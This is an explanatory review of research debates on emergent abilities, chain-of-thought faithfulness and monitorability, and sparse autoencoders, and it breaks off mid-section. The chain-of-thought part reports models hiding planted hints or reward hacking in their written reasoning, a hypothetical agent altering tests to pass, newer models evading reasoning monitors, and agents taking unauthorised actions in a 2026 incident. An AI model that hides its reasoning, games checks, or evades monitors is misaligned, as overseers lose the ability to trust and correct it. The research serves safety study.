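Some of the evidence for real transitions is weak. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports a transition in a model with 3.6 million parameters trained on Shakespeare. The transition appears in vocabulary statistics but not in the ordinary loss curves. Schaeffer and colleagues warned about this kind of search for measures that show a jump, so the result needs replication before it can count as strong evidence.

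### Where the dispute stands in December 2026

Recent surveys mostly accept both sides' main evidence. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, conclude that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes among jumps created by a metric, transitions that depend on a system's finite size, and the formation of a new mechanism. The most recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), also finds that metrics explain some jumps but not all, citing sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples, and in models' internal representations.

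Part of the remaining disagreement is about the word "emergent". Berti and colleagues argue that a sudden rise in a score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence as physicists and biologists understand it. They would look for a compact mechanism inside the model that explains the ability, then check whether altering it changes the behaviour. Most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have not been tested this way. Havlík (2025) goes further in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, arguing that neural networks show genuine emergence as complex systems and that the debate over metrics and loss thresholds misses this. That view is compatible with everything Schaeffer and colleagues found about scoring.

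A current answer might run:

Evidence as of December 2026 indicates that all-or-nothing scoring and small test sets produced some of the sudden jumps reported in 2022. Other jumps appear even with continuous measures, most clearly during the training of individual models. Developers can forecast a model's overall loss fairly well but have no generally reliable way to forecast when a particular ability will appear. It is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

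The statement about forecasting is the first to recheck, because much of its evidence comes from 2023 and 2024. Berti and colleagues list several newer approaches, such as predicting a model's task scores from its loss or using easier tasks as proxies.

This position rules out two common answers. The outdated one might run:

"Yes. As language models grow, they suddenly acquire new abilities that nobody could have predicted from smaller models."

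That presents the 2022 interpretation as established fact. It leaves out the effect of the metric, which Wei and colleagues themselves had raised, and treats size as the cause when training data and pretraining loss also matter.

The over-corrected answer might run:

"No. Researchers proved in 2023 that emergent abilities are an illusion. With the right metric, progress is always smooth and predictable."

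Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed to prove this. Du and colleagues found thresholds that remain when the metric changes, and the 2024 study of multiple-choice tests showed that a continuous metric does not guarantee predictability. An answer that cites only the 2023 paper may sound sceptical and well informed, so this error is harder to notice than the first.

New texts still repeat claims from early in the dispute. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, has a passage on language models that credits Wei and colleagues with making the comparison to a phase transition "concrete and rigorous" and mentions that their paper has more than 5,500 citations.

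*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, October 2026), a textbook written for their graduate course, gives both the 2022 claim and the 2023 argument that it is a mirage. This history is accurate, but the passage leaves out the loss thresholds and the jumps during training. A language model that learned about the dispute only from this passage could present the 2023 rebuttal as the last word.

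## Whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer

Language models usually answer hard questions better if they write out some reasoning first. In the early 2020s, many researchers thought this reasoning also showed how the model worked. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cite four papers from 2022 and 2023 that made such claims. They point out that these claims hold only if the written reasoning faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer, which training does not guarantee. The model generates its reasoning token by token, like any other text, and can give a plausible explanation that is false.

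The early view is still common. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that built chain of thought into a model or dataset (244 of 1,000) also treated it as a way to make the model interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so. Training data that includes this literature therefore repeats the early view many times, often in new papers.

Experiments from 2023 onwards showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out things that affected the answer. Since 2025 researchers have argued over how much this matters for safety and how well anyone can measure it.

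### Biased prompts and altered reasoning

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts that contained a hidden bias. For example, the correct answer to every worked example might be option A. The models' answers to new questions shifted towards the bias, but their written reasoning gave other grounds and did not mention it. Because the researchers had planted the bias, they knew of at least one cause that the reasoning should have included. The experiment shows that such omissions happen, but not how common they are in ordinary use, without a planted bias.

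Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic, asked instead whether the answer depends on the reasoning at all. They had a 175-billion-parameter chat model answer questions from eight multiple-choice tests and collected 100 samples of reasoning per question, each about four sentences long. Then they altered the text in four ways:

1. They cut it off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer.
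2. They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the first model continue from there.
3. They replaced all of it with dots.
4. They had a model reword it.

For the first two changes, they plotted how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the reasoning came before the cut or the mistake. The area above this curve measures how much the model relied on its written reasoning, and it is 0 if the answer never changed.

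| Test | Reliance (cutting) | Reliance (mistakes) | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On AQuA, the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time, so the model could nearly always have given the same answer without writing any reasoning. Relying on the reasoning did not always make the model much more accurate. Reasoning raised accuracy on LogiQA by only one percentage point, yet the model relied on it more there than on any other test except AQuA.

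The dots did not improve accuracy, which suggests that reasoning helps through its content, not just by giving the model more time to compute. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, so the exact phrasing probably carried no extra information.

Lanham and colleagues also compared how often reasoning changed the answer in models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tests, it did so more often for a 13-billion-parameter model than for a 175-billion-parameter one, and they concluded that larger, more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. This conclusion needs care because a model that can answer a question without reasoning will score low on this measure whatever it writes, and large models can answer more questions that way. On addition problems of varying difficulty, models of the same size relied less on their reasoning for the easier sums.

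*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, a 2026 review, describes later work in which models' reliance on their written reasoning varied with task difficulty and training, not model size. The finding that bigger models are less faithful has therefore been revised too.

None of these tests settles whether the reasoning is faithful. A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even if that reasoning omits another cause, and reasoning that has no effect on the answer could still accurately describe how the model reached it.

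### Hints given to reasoning models

By 2025 developers were selling reasoning models, which they had trained to write long chains of thought before answering. Researchers at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using a version of Turpin's design. They added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or invented metadata that contained an answer. When a model used the hint, they checked whether it mentioned the hint in its reasoning.

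Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. For hints that raised ethical problems, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out a hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

The IBTimes UK headline *AI's 'Thinking' Text Is Hiding the Real Reasoning 75% of the Time* misrepresents this result. When one model followed a planted hint, its reasoning left out the hint 75% of the time. That figure does not measure how often the model's reasoning is false when there is no planted hint.

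The Anthropic team expected that a model trained to rely more on its reasoning would mention hints more often. They trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, and the rate rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. In another experiment, they rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to choose them on more than 99% of prompts, but in most scenarios its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

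These rates are low, but reasoning models seem to do better than earlier models. Chua and Evans, who also planted cues, concluded this in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports especially large gaps for a cue based on unethically obtained information. On that cue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43.8 percentage points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and DeepSeek R1 scored 32.8 points above DeepSeek V3.

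### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Most users never plant a hint, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested plain factual questions, asking each in two opposite forms. Asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In one example, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these attempts, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks acceptable by itself, but they are inconsistent because the first relies on a comparison between continents that the second dismisses.

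The full test used 4,834 pairs of questions and 15 models, with ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful if a model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the mistakes matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49%. DeepSeek R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning had two unfaithful pairs, or 0.04%.

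Earlier versions of the paper gave higher rates, from 3.2% to 19.6%. The rates fell after Arcuschin and colleagues removed more of the ambiguous questions. The version published at ICML in 2026 has the lower figures, but a language model trained on the 2025 preprint may still give the higher ones.

The contradictions might also arise because a change in wording leads a model to recall different facts. In that case, its reasoning could accurately show how it reached its answer, even if some of the facts were wrong. In the median model, 18% of the unfaithful pairs had the same facts on both sides but different arguments, which faulty recall cannot explain. But in about half of the pairs, only the facts differed. Arcuschin and colleagues think that models choose facts to suit an answer in these cases too, though they do not claim to have proved it. They have early evidence from probes that the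 lean towards yes or no exists before the reasoning begins.

The researchers also examined correct answers to 215 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One problem was to find the whole numbers n for which an equation has solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried a single example for n = 2, then wrote that a "careful examination" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. In all three pairs they tested, the reasoning model took such unjustified shortcuts less often than the ordinary model from the same developer.

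Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that reading a model's reasoning is often more useful for rejecting a bad answer than for confirming a good one. They add that most of the reasoning they saw was faithful, a point that is easy to leave out when summarizing the paper.

### Why a missing hint differs from a hidden computation

Some people thought early on that the sceptics had gone too far. In the 2024 post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist accepted that reasoning does not always reflect how a model solved a problem, but objected to the "casual, generalized skepticism" that people drew from this. Other ways of explaining a model's behaviour also have problems with faithfulness, and they usually tell the reader less.

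The Anthropic team noted as an important limitation that the questions in their experiment were not hard enough to require written reasoning. A transformer runs through its layers once for each token it writes, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before the next token. Choosing option A because a professor favours it takes very little computation and fits easily within one such pass, so the model can do this without mentioning the professor in its written reasoning.

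A long computation is harder to leave out of the written reasoning. Suppose the hint is in a cipher that takes thirty steps to decode, each depending on the one before. If the model cannot do all thirty in one pass, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A reader then has a good chance of seeing that the model was decoding something. The same should hold for a plan to deceive someone, if the plan is too complicated for the model to work out without writing.

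METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this idea by giving models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that use. Monitoring also became more reliable as the reasoning became more complex. Emmons and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025).

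These researchers were mostly asking about monitorability rather than faithfulness. A coding agent might write, "I'll change the test so that it passes, because time is short." If time pressure didn't influence the decision, the reasoning is unfaithful, but a monitor can still catch the cheating. Another agent's reasoning might be faithful but hard to monitor, because it describes the work accurately in such technical terms that the monitor misses a serious mistake.

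In July 2025 more than 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and elsewhere described monitorability as "a new and fragile opportunity" for safety. They considered it an opportunity because many of today's models reason in ordinary language that people and other models can read, and fragile because future models may not. For instance, training that rewards only the final answer does not directly reward keeping the reasoning readable.

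*Monitoring Monitorability* (2026), by Melody Guan, Miles Wang and others, turned the idea into something researchers can measure. It defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of what a model does. The property may be why the model gave an answer, which steps it took, or whether the result is harmful. To test the first of these, researchers compare the model's answers with and without a hint. Let p₁ be the probability of the hinted answer when the hint is present and p₀ the probability when it is absent. The hint must then have influenced at least this fraction of the hinted answers:

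R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence in a fraction m of those answers, the score is:

score = min(1, m / R)

For example, if a hint raises the probability of an answer from 0.2 to 0.5, R is 0.6. Reasoning that acknowledges the hint in 30% of those answers scores 0.5, half the minimum expected from a full account. A low raw percentage is therefore not always a failure, because the model might have given some of the same answers without the hint.

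### Failures where the reasoning was necessary

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (October 2026), Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues reported exceptions to a simple rule that METR's result suggests, that monitoring works whenever the model needs its reasoning to reach the answer. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, patients' records with up to 22 facts and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of the right answer without reasoning. Then they removed one fact at a time to see how much the success rate fell, and scored the reasoning with the formula above.

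The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never cited either as a factor. The model could not have reached the diagnosis without reasoning, so the written reasoning was not just a justification for an answer it already had.

The patient's sex and the thyroxine entry affected the answer mainly by changing the course of the reasoning, even though the reasoning did not name them as influences. To test whether the model added their effect at the last moment, the researchers kept the reasoning fixed and inserted the missing fact only at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

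Bürger and colleagues do not think this contradicts the earlier results, because a task can require reasoning even when the monitored behaviour does not. They suggest that monitoring becomes reliable when the behaviour itself takes many consecutive steps, as it very probably did in the experiments by Emmons and colleagues. A subtle bias in a diagnosis or a preference for one job applicant over another does not take many steps, whereas a long plan to sabotage a project probably would.

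The models tested had at most 31 billion parameters, and the tasks were harmless stand-ins for dangerous behaviour. The score also rests on the assumption that the reasoning ought to mention any fact that substantially affects the answer, which not everyone would accept. But the results are still enough to reject the simple rule.

How much a model can do without writing out its reasoning also changes from one model to the next. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The model could also complete many more tasks with no chain of thought. Google DeepMind called monitoring of Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" than for past models, though it still found the reasoning legible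 and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

These reports rest mainly on the developers' own tests, which outsiders cannot easily repeat, and the three developers use different methods. None of them publishes all five indicators that Davies and Bearman recommend. Still, the reports go against the companies' interests, so the direction of the change is fairly credible.

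### Disagreement over the measurements

Nobody can observe a model's true reasoning and compare it with the text, so all the faithfulness figures rely on indirect measures, such as whether the text mentions a hint or whether cutting the text changes the answer. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) states that no gold standard exists. It examines whether training a model to do better on one measure also improves its score on others, but such agreement would not show that the measures are accurate.

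*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) warns that expert labels of reasoning as faithful or unfaithful may be an unsound standard, because people cannot see inside the model either. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) instead built tasks in which the model's output reveals what it must have computed along the way. They checked existing metrics against this known truth and stated the result in their title, *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*.

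This challenge is serious but has limits. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the known truth in such tests is specific to particular tasks, so the results may not carry over to other tasks and models. In hint experiments, researchers also know part of the truth, because they planted one of the causes of the answer. These experiments can show that the reasoning left out that cause, but not that the rest of the reasoning is accurate.

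Even judging whether a model's reasoning mentions a hint is harder than it seems. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hints, in 41,832 runs. When models followed a hint, the share of cases in which their reasoning acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

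DeepSeek R1 scored about 75% in this study, almost twice Anthropic's figure of 39%. The two studies used different prompts, model versions and ways of classifying the reasoning, so the gap has no single explanation. To isolate the effect of the classifier, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 answers. The first searched for set phrases. The second ran the same search, then used a panel of three language models when the search found nothing. The third had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

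| Model | Phrase search | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models by the second method and seventh by the third. The two methods differed most on hints that appealed to a professor's opinion, with faithfulness rates of 97.3% and 53.9%. In 883 of those cases, the second method counted the reasoning as faithful and Claude, the judge in the third method, did not. The reverse happened only twice. The reasoning can mention the professor early on and then support the answer on other grounds. Whether that counts as an acknowledgement depends on what the researcher wants to know.

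Researchers also have to choose which answers to include, and most hint studies count only the cases where the model changed its answer. "Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity" also considers the 67 to 76% of cases where the model kept its correct answer despite a misleading cue, and finds that the reasoning often fails to mention the cue in these cases too. One could reply that a cue that didn't change the answer doesn't belong in the explanation.

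What a monitor can detect also depends on which text it reads. Reasoning models write a chain of thought and then a separate answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a model followed a hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. Some of these keywords, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", are common in any reasoning, so the search probably counted some texts as acknowledging the hint when they did not. But the gap between the two kinds of text is very large. For GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the chains of thought contained a keyword, compared with none of the 819 answers. A user who sees only the answer, or a summary of the reasoning, may therefore miss an acknowledgement that appears in the full chain of thought.

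Most of these studies put the hint in the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) also put it in material returned by a tool, as happens when an AI agent reads someone's email. In one scenario, the model saw signs of the user's politics before answering a question about a county board's vote on resettling refugees. All 15 open-weight models were less likely to write in their reasoning that they had decided to suit the user when the signs came from a tool, and also when they had to infer the user's views from raw documents. A second judge confirmed the pattern but gave higher rates for every model and ranked some of them differently, so comparisons made with one judge seem more reliable than any absolute rate.

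### Separate evidence for faithfulness and monitorability

In November 2026, Li, Ma and colleagues argued in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that researchers should stop using evidence for faithfulness to support claims about monitorability, and vice versa. They offered a case study in each direction.

In the first, DeepSeek-14B analysed computer code for security flaws. The researchers found a direction in its activations associated with identifying a flaw. Removing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed 5 to 11, which suggests some link between the stated reasoning and the computation. They then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, but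 its grades were right only 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by grading everything "correct".

In one case, the jury accepted an analysis in which null characters inside a piece of text could make a program write past the end of its memory. The flaw did not exist, because the functions involved all stop at the same null character, and the jury had all the information needed to notice this. Two human experts with the same material agreed with each other moderately well, and much better than the jury agreed with either of them.

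In the second study, the researchers told the same model that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. A GPT-5.4 monitor correctly identified whether the answer had changed in all 22 test cases. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism behind the change failed. Although 73% of the reasoning texts mentioned the expert's influence, the researchers could not establish whether they described it accurately.

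Neither study separates the two properties cleanly. Fifteen changed verdicts against as many as eleven is thin evidence for faithfulness, as Li and colleagues partly acknowledge when they say it falls short of full validation. In the second study, a rule based only on the final answer also got all 22 cases right, so the monitor's success doesn't show that the reasoning helped. The argument is more convincing than the experiments. A monitor can fail because the reasoning is misleading or because the subject is too hard for it. Developers can't tell which from a bad score alone, and if they blame the reasoning, they could work on the wrong problem.

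Li and colleagues want anyone making a claim about written reasoning to specify the property, the text the monitor saw, and the evidence for each link from the model's computation to the monitor's verdict. They label untested links as assumptions. By that standard, their second study supports using the monitor to flag similar cases, but it doesn't support presenting the reasoning to users as an account of how the model reached its answer.

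### The position in December 2026

Written reasoning is useful but incomplete evidence of how a model reached its answer. It often omits simple influences, such as a hint or a detail about a person. It is more informative when the behaviour takes many steps that the model cannot carry out without writing, although the newest models can do more without writing. Published rates are specific to particular models, hints and classifiers, so "Models hide their reasoning 75% of the time" is wrong as a general statement, even though it comes from a real experiment.

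The claim that users can see why a model gave an answer by reading its written reasoning is out of date. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that the reasoning can leave out a cause of the answer, and nothing since has restored the claim. Newer reasoning models leave out causes less often, but a reader still cannot tell whether a particular piece of reasoning is complete.

Later work counts against the opposite answer, that the reasoning is made up after the fact and worthless as evidence. That answer relies on experiments from 2023 and early 2025. Monitors that read the reasoning have reliably caught models cheating on coding tasks, according to 2025 work that Bürger and colleagues cite. After AI agents took unauthorised actions in a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, OpenAI said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught them if it had been running.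 OpenAI was judging its own system, but its claim fits METR's results. If a model writes that it is going to cheat, the reader has good reason to look closely at what it did, but the reader learns much less from reasoning that contains nothing suspicious.

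## What sparse autoencoders can and cannot do

A model's written reasoning can leave out much of what produced an answer, so interpretability researchers also study the model's activations. For about two years, their most popular tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which they hoped would split activations into the concepts the model actually uses. In early 2025, tests showed that simpler methods did better on several practical tasks. Since then, researchers have argued about which tasks suit SAEs and whether the usual benchmarks can distinguish good SAEs from bad ones.

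### Superposition and the parts of an SAE

Single neurons are a poor place to look for concepts, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. It holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. Korznikov and colleagues write an activation x as:

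x = Σⱼ aⱼfⱼ

Here fⱼ is the direction of feature j and aⱼ is its strength, which is zero for most features at any moment.

A small example shows why most of the strengths must be zero. In two dimensions, three features can point 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength 1, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths. But if all three are active with equal strength, they cancel out, and the strengths can't be recovered because the activation is zero.

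An SAE tries to recover the directions and strengths from the activations alone. It works in four steps:

1. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset and sets low values to zero: z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc).
2. The result, z, is the sparse code. Each of its entries is called a latent, and only a few are above zero for any one token.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one learned direction dⱼ per latent: x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + b_dec.
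4. Training adjusts all the weights to make the rebuilt activation accurate and the code sparse.

In the standard version, the fourth step minimises this loss, averaged over many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on active latents, weighted by λ. Some newer designs drop the penalty and instead keep only the largest latent values, or zero out every value below a learned threshold. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. These SAEs turned 2,304 activation values into 73,728 latents, with between 80 and 320 active at a time.

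Researchers train an SAE without specifying which concepts it should find. After training, they usually have a language model read the texts that activate a latent most strongly and suggest a label, such as "sports teams".

The loss does not measure whether an SAE's latents match the model's real features, so training can favour latents that don't. Suppose two features always occur together, each with strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. An SAE with one latent for each feature has a sparsity penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a single latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the activation equally well, with a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the merged latent, although the model has two features.

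To steer a model with an SAE, researchers set one latent to a chosen value α. Jørgensen and Hansen add the reconstruction error back afterwards, so that the SAE's inaccuracy doesn't affect the model. The other terms then cancel, leaving:

x_new = x + (α − zⱼ)dⱼ

Steering with a latent means moving the activation along one direction. Other methods do the same but find the direction differently.

### The optimism of 2023 and 2024

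In 2023 Anthropic and a second group of researchers trained SAEs on small language models and found latents with simple meanings. Peng and colleagues give "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers" as examples. In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models, and OpenAI applied it to GPT-4. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from the work on Claude. Turning it up changed what the chatbot wrote, so the feature evidently influenced the output and was not just correlated with the topic.

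Google DeepMind then released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. Training the collection took more than a fifth as much computation as training GPT-3. Using that much computation made sense if SAEs were a step towards a complete list of a model's concepts, which some researchers hoped to search for dangerous ones.

A few striking features cannot support the claim of a complete inventory, and there was little evidence from practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) cite three earlier studies in which SAEs helped with such a task, each examining a single example in detail. They knew of only two in which SAEs did not help.

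### Steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on a much larger scale. For each of two layers in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, it used 500 concepts taken from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. Methods that learn from examples received 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

The steered model then had to follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into its response. A language model judged whether the response included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f), giving 0, 1 or 2 for each. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

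score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. A fluent paragraph about the Golden Gate Bridge scores 0 if the user asked for a recipe and didn't get one. Steering too strongly tends to cause this failure, so Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept on half of the instructions and scored the best one on the other half.

They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text, using AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

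| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a new method that learns one direction for both jobs | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent with the concept's published label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

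Difference in means is a very simple method. It subtracts the average activation of texts without the concept from the average activation of texts with it, and uses the result as the direction. It beat the SAE at both tasks.

The results are more mixed than the paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", suggests. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but steered worse than the SAE, which shows that a direction that correlates with a concept does not necessarily produce it when used for steering.

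Much of the SAE's weakness in detection came from the labels on its latents. Using labelled examples instead of the published label to choose the latent raised its score from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so detection was not a very demanding test. The new choice of latent did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues still attribute the SAEs' poor performance at least partly to the automatic labels, which often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

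Jørgensen and Hansen followed up on this suspicion in May 2026. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents in Gemma-2-9B that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive elsewhere. They also required some evidence that a latent affects the model's output, though this requirement turned out to matter little. They kept the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag.

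On several forums, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. The gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed on the score for including the concept, so the latents usually did produce the topics on their labels, and good labels evidently matter a great deal.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it seems, because Jørgensen and Hansen did not run LoRA on their own concepts. They compared their scores with scores published in 2025 for different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange topics than on the original concepts, perhaps because the labels are simpler, and LoRA might well have improved too. The experiment also kept only the best 50 matches, so it shows what well-chosen latents can do. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may not find one that works.

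One of their criticisms of AxBench appears to be mistaken. They say Wu and colleagues used a single steering strength for all features, but the AxBench paper says the strength was chosen separately for each concept.

Neither side expects SAEs to replace prompting. Developers train chatbots to follow instructions, so chatbots are good at writing about a topic when asked. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features a form of "controlled damage" and see it as useful mainly in research, where researchers can use it to check whether a latent has the effect its label describes.

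### Probing

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs make better classifiers. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. Their main baseline was a standard linear probe, logistic regression, trained on Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text. For the SAE version, they passed the same activations through a Gemma Scope SAE, kept the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes, and trained the probe on those.

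They expected SAEs to help most when the training data were poor. A probe that uses thousands of raw values and has only a handful of examples can easily fit a coincidence in the data, and a probe that uses a few meaningful latents should be less likely to. So they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class up to 19 times as common as the other, flipped up to half of the labels, and tested the probes on texts unlike the training texts.

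For the first two conditions, the researchers simulated a practitioner who picks whichever of five ordinary methods does best on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the choices to test whether these would improve the results. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. With scarce or unbalanced data, the results did not improve meaningfully.

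When labels were wrong or texts were unfamiliar, validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average. In one example of how an SAE probe can fail, a latent for mentions of living rooms identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (an AUROC of 0.99) but scored only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. The latent did not activate on the French phrase at all.

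Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues could not check this directly without Anthropic's dataset, but they showed how such a result could arise. Their own SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets when both used just the last token. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token in the text. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines also had a good way to use every token, so most of the apparent advantage came from comparing the SAE probes with a weaker baseline.

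In a Google DeepMind test published in March 2025, ordinary linear probes were much better at detecting harmful intent than SAE probes that used only a few latents. The test prompts differed from the training data.

Researchers disagreed about how much to conclude about SAEs from this result. Some argued that a good SAE should find a concept like harmful intent. A narrow loss for SAE probes might not have mattered, but such a large gap suggests that the SAE missed the concept or represented it badly. Others replied that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not make a better classifier, because an ordinary probe already has access to the same information. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their study and suggest testing SAEs on models whose true features are known, such as models trained on board games.

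The counterargument is sound, because a poor result in probing is much better evidence that SAEs make poor probes than that they fail to find a model's features. But someone choosing a method for detecting harmful prompts only needs to know that SAEs make poor probes.

### How opinion turned

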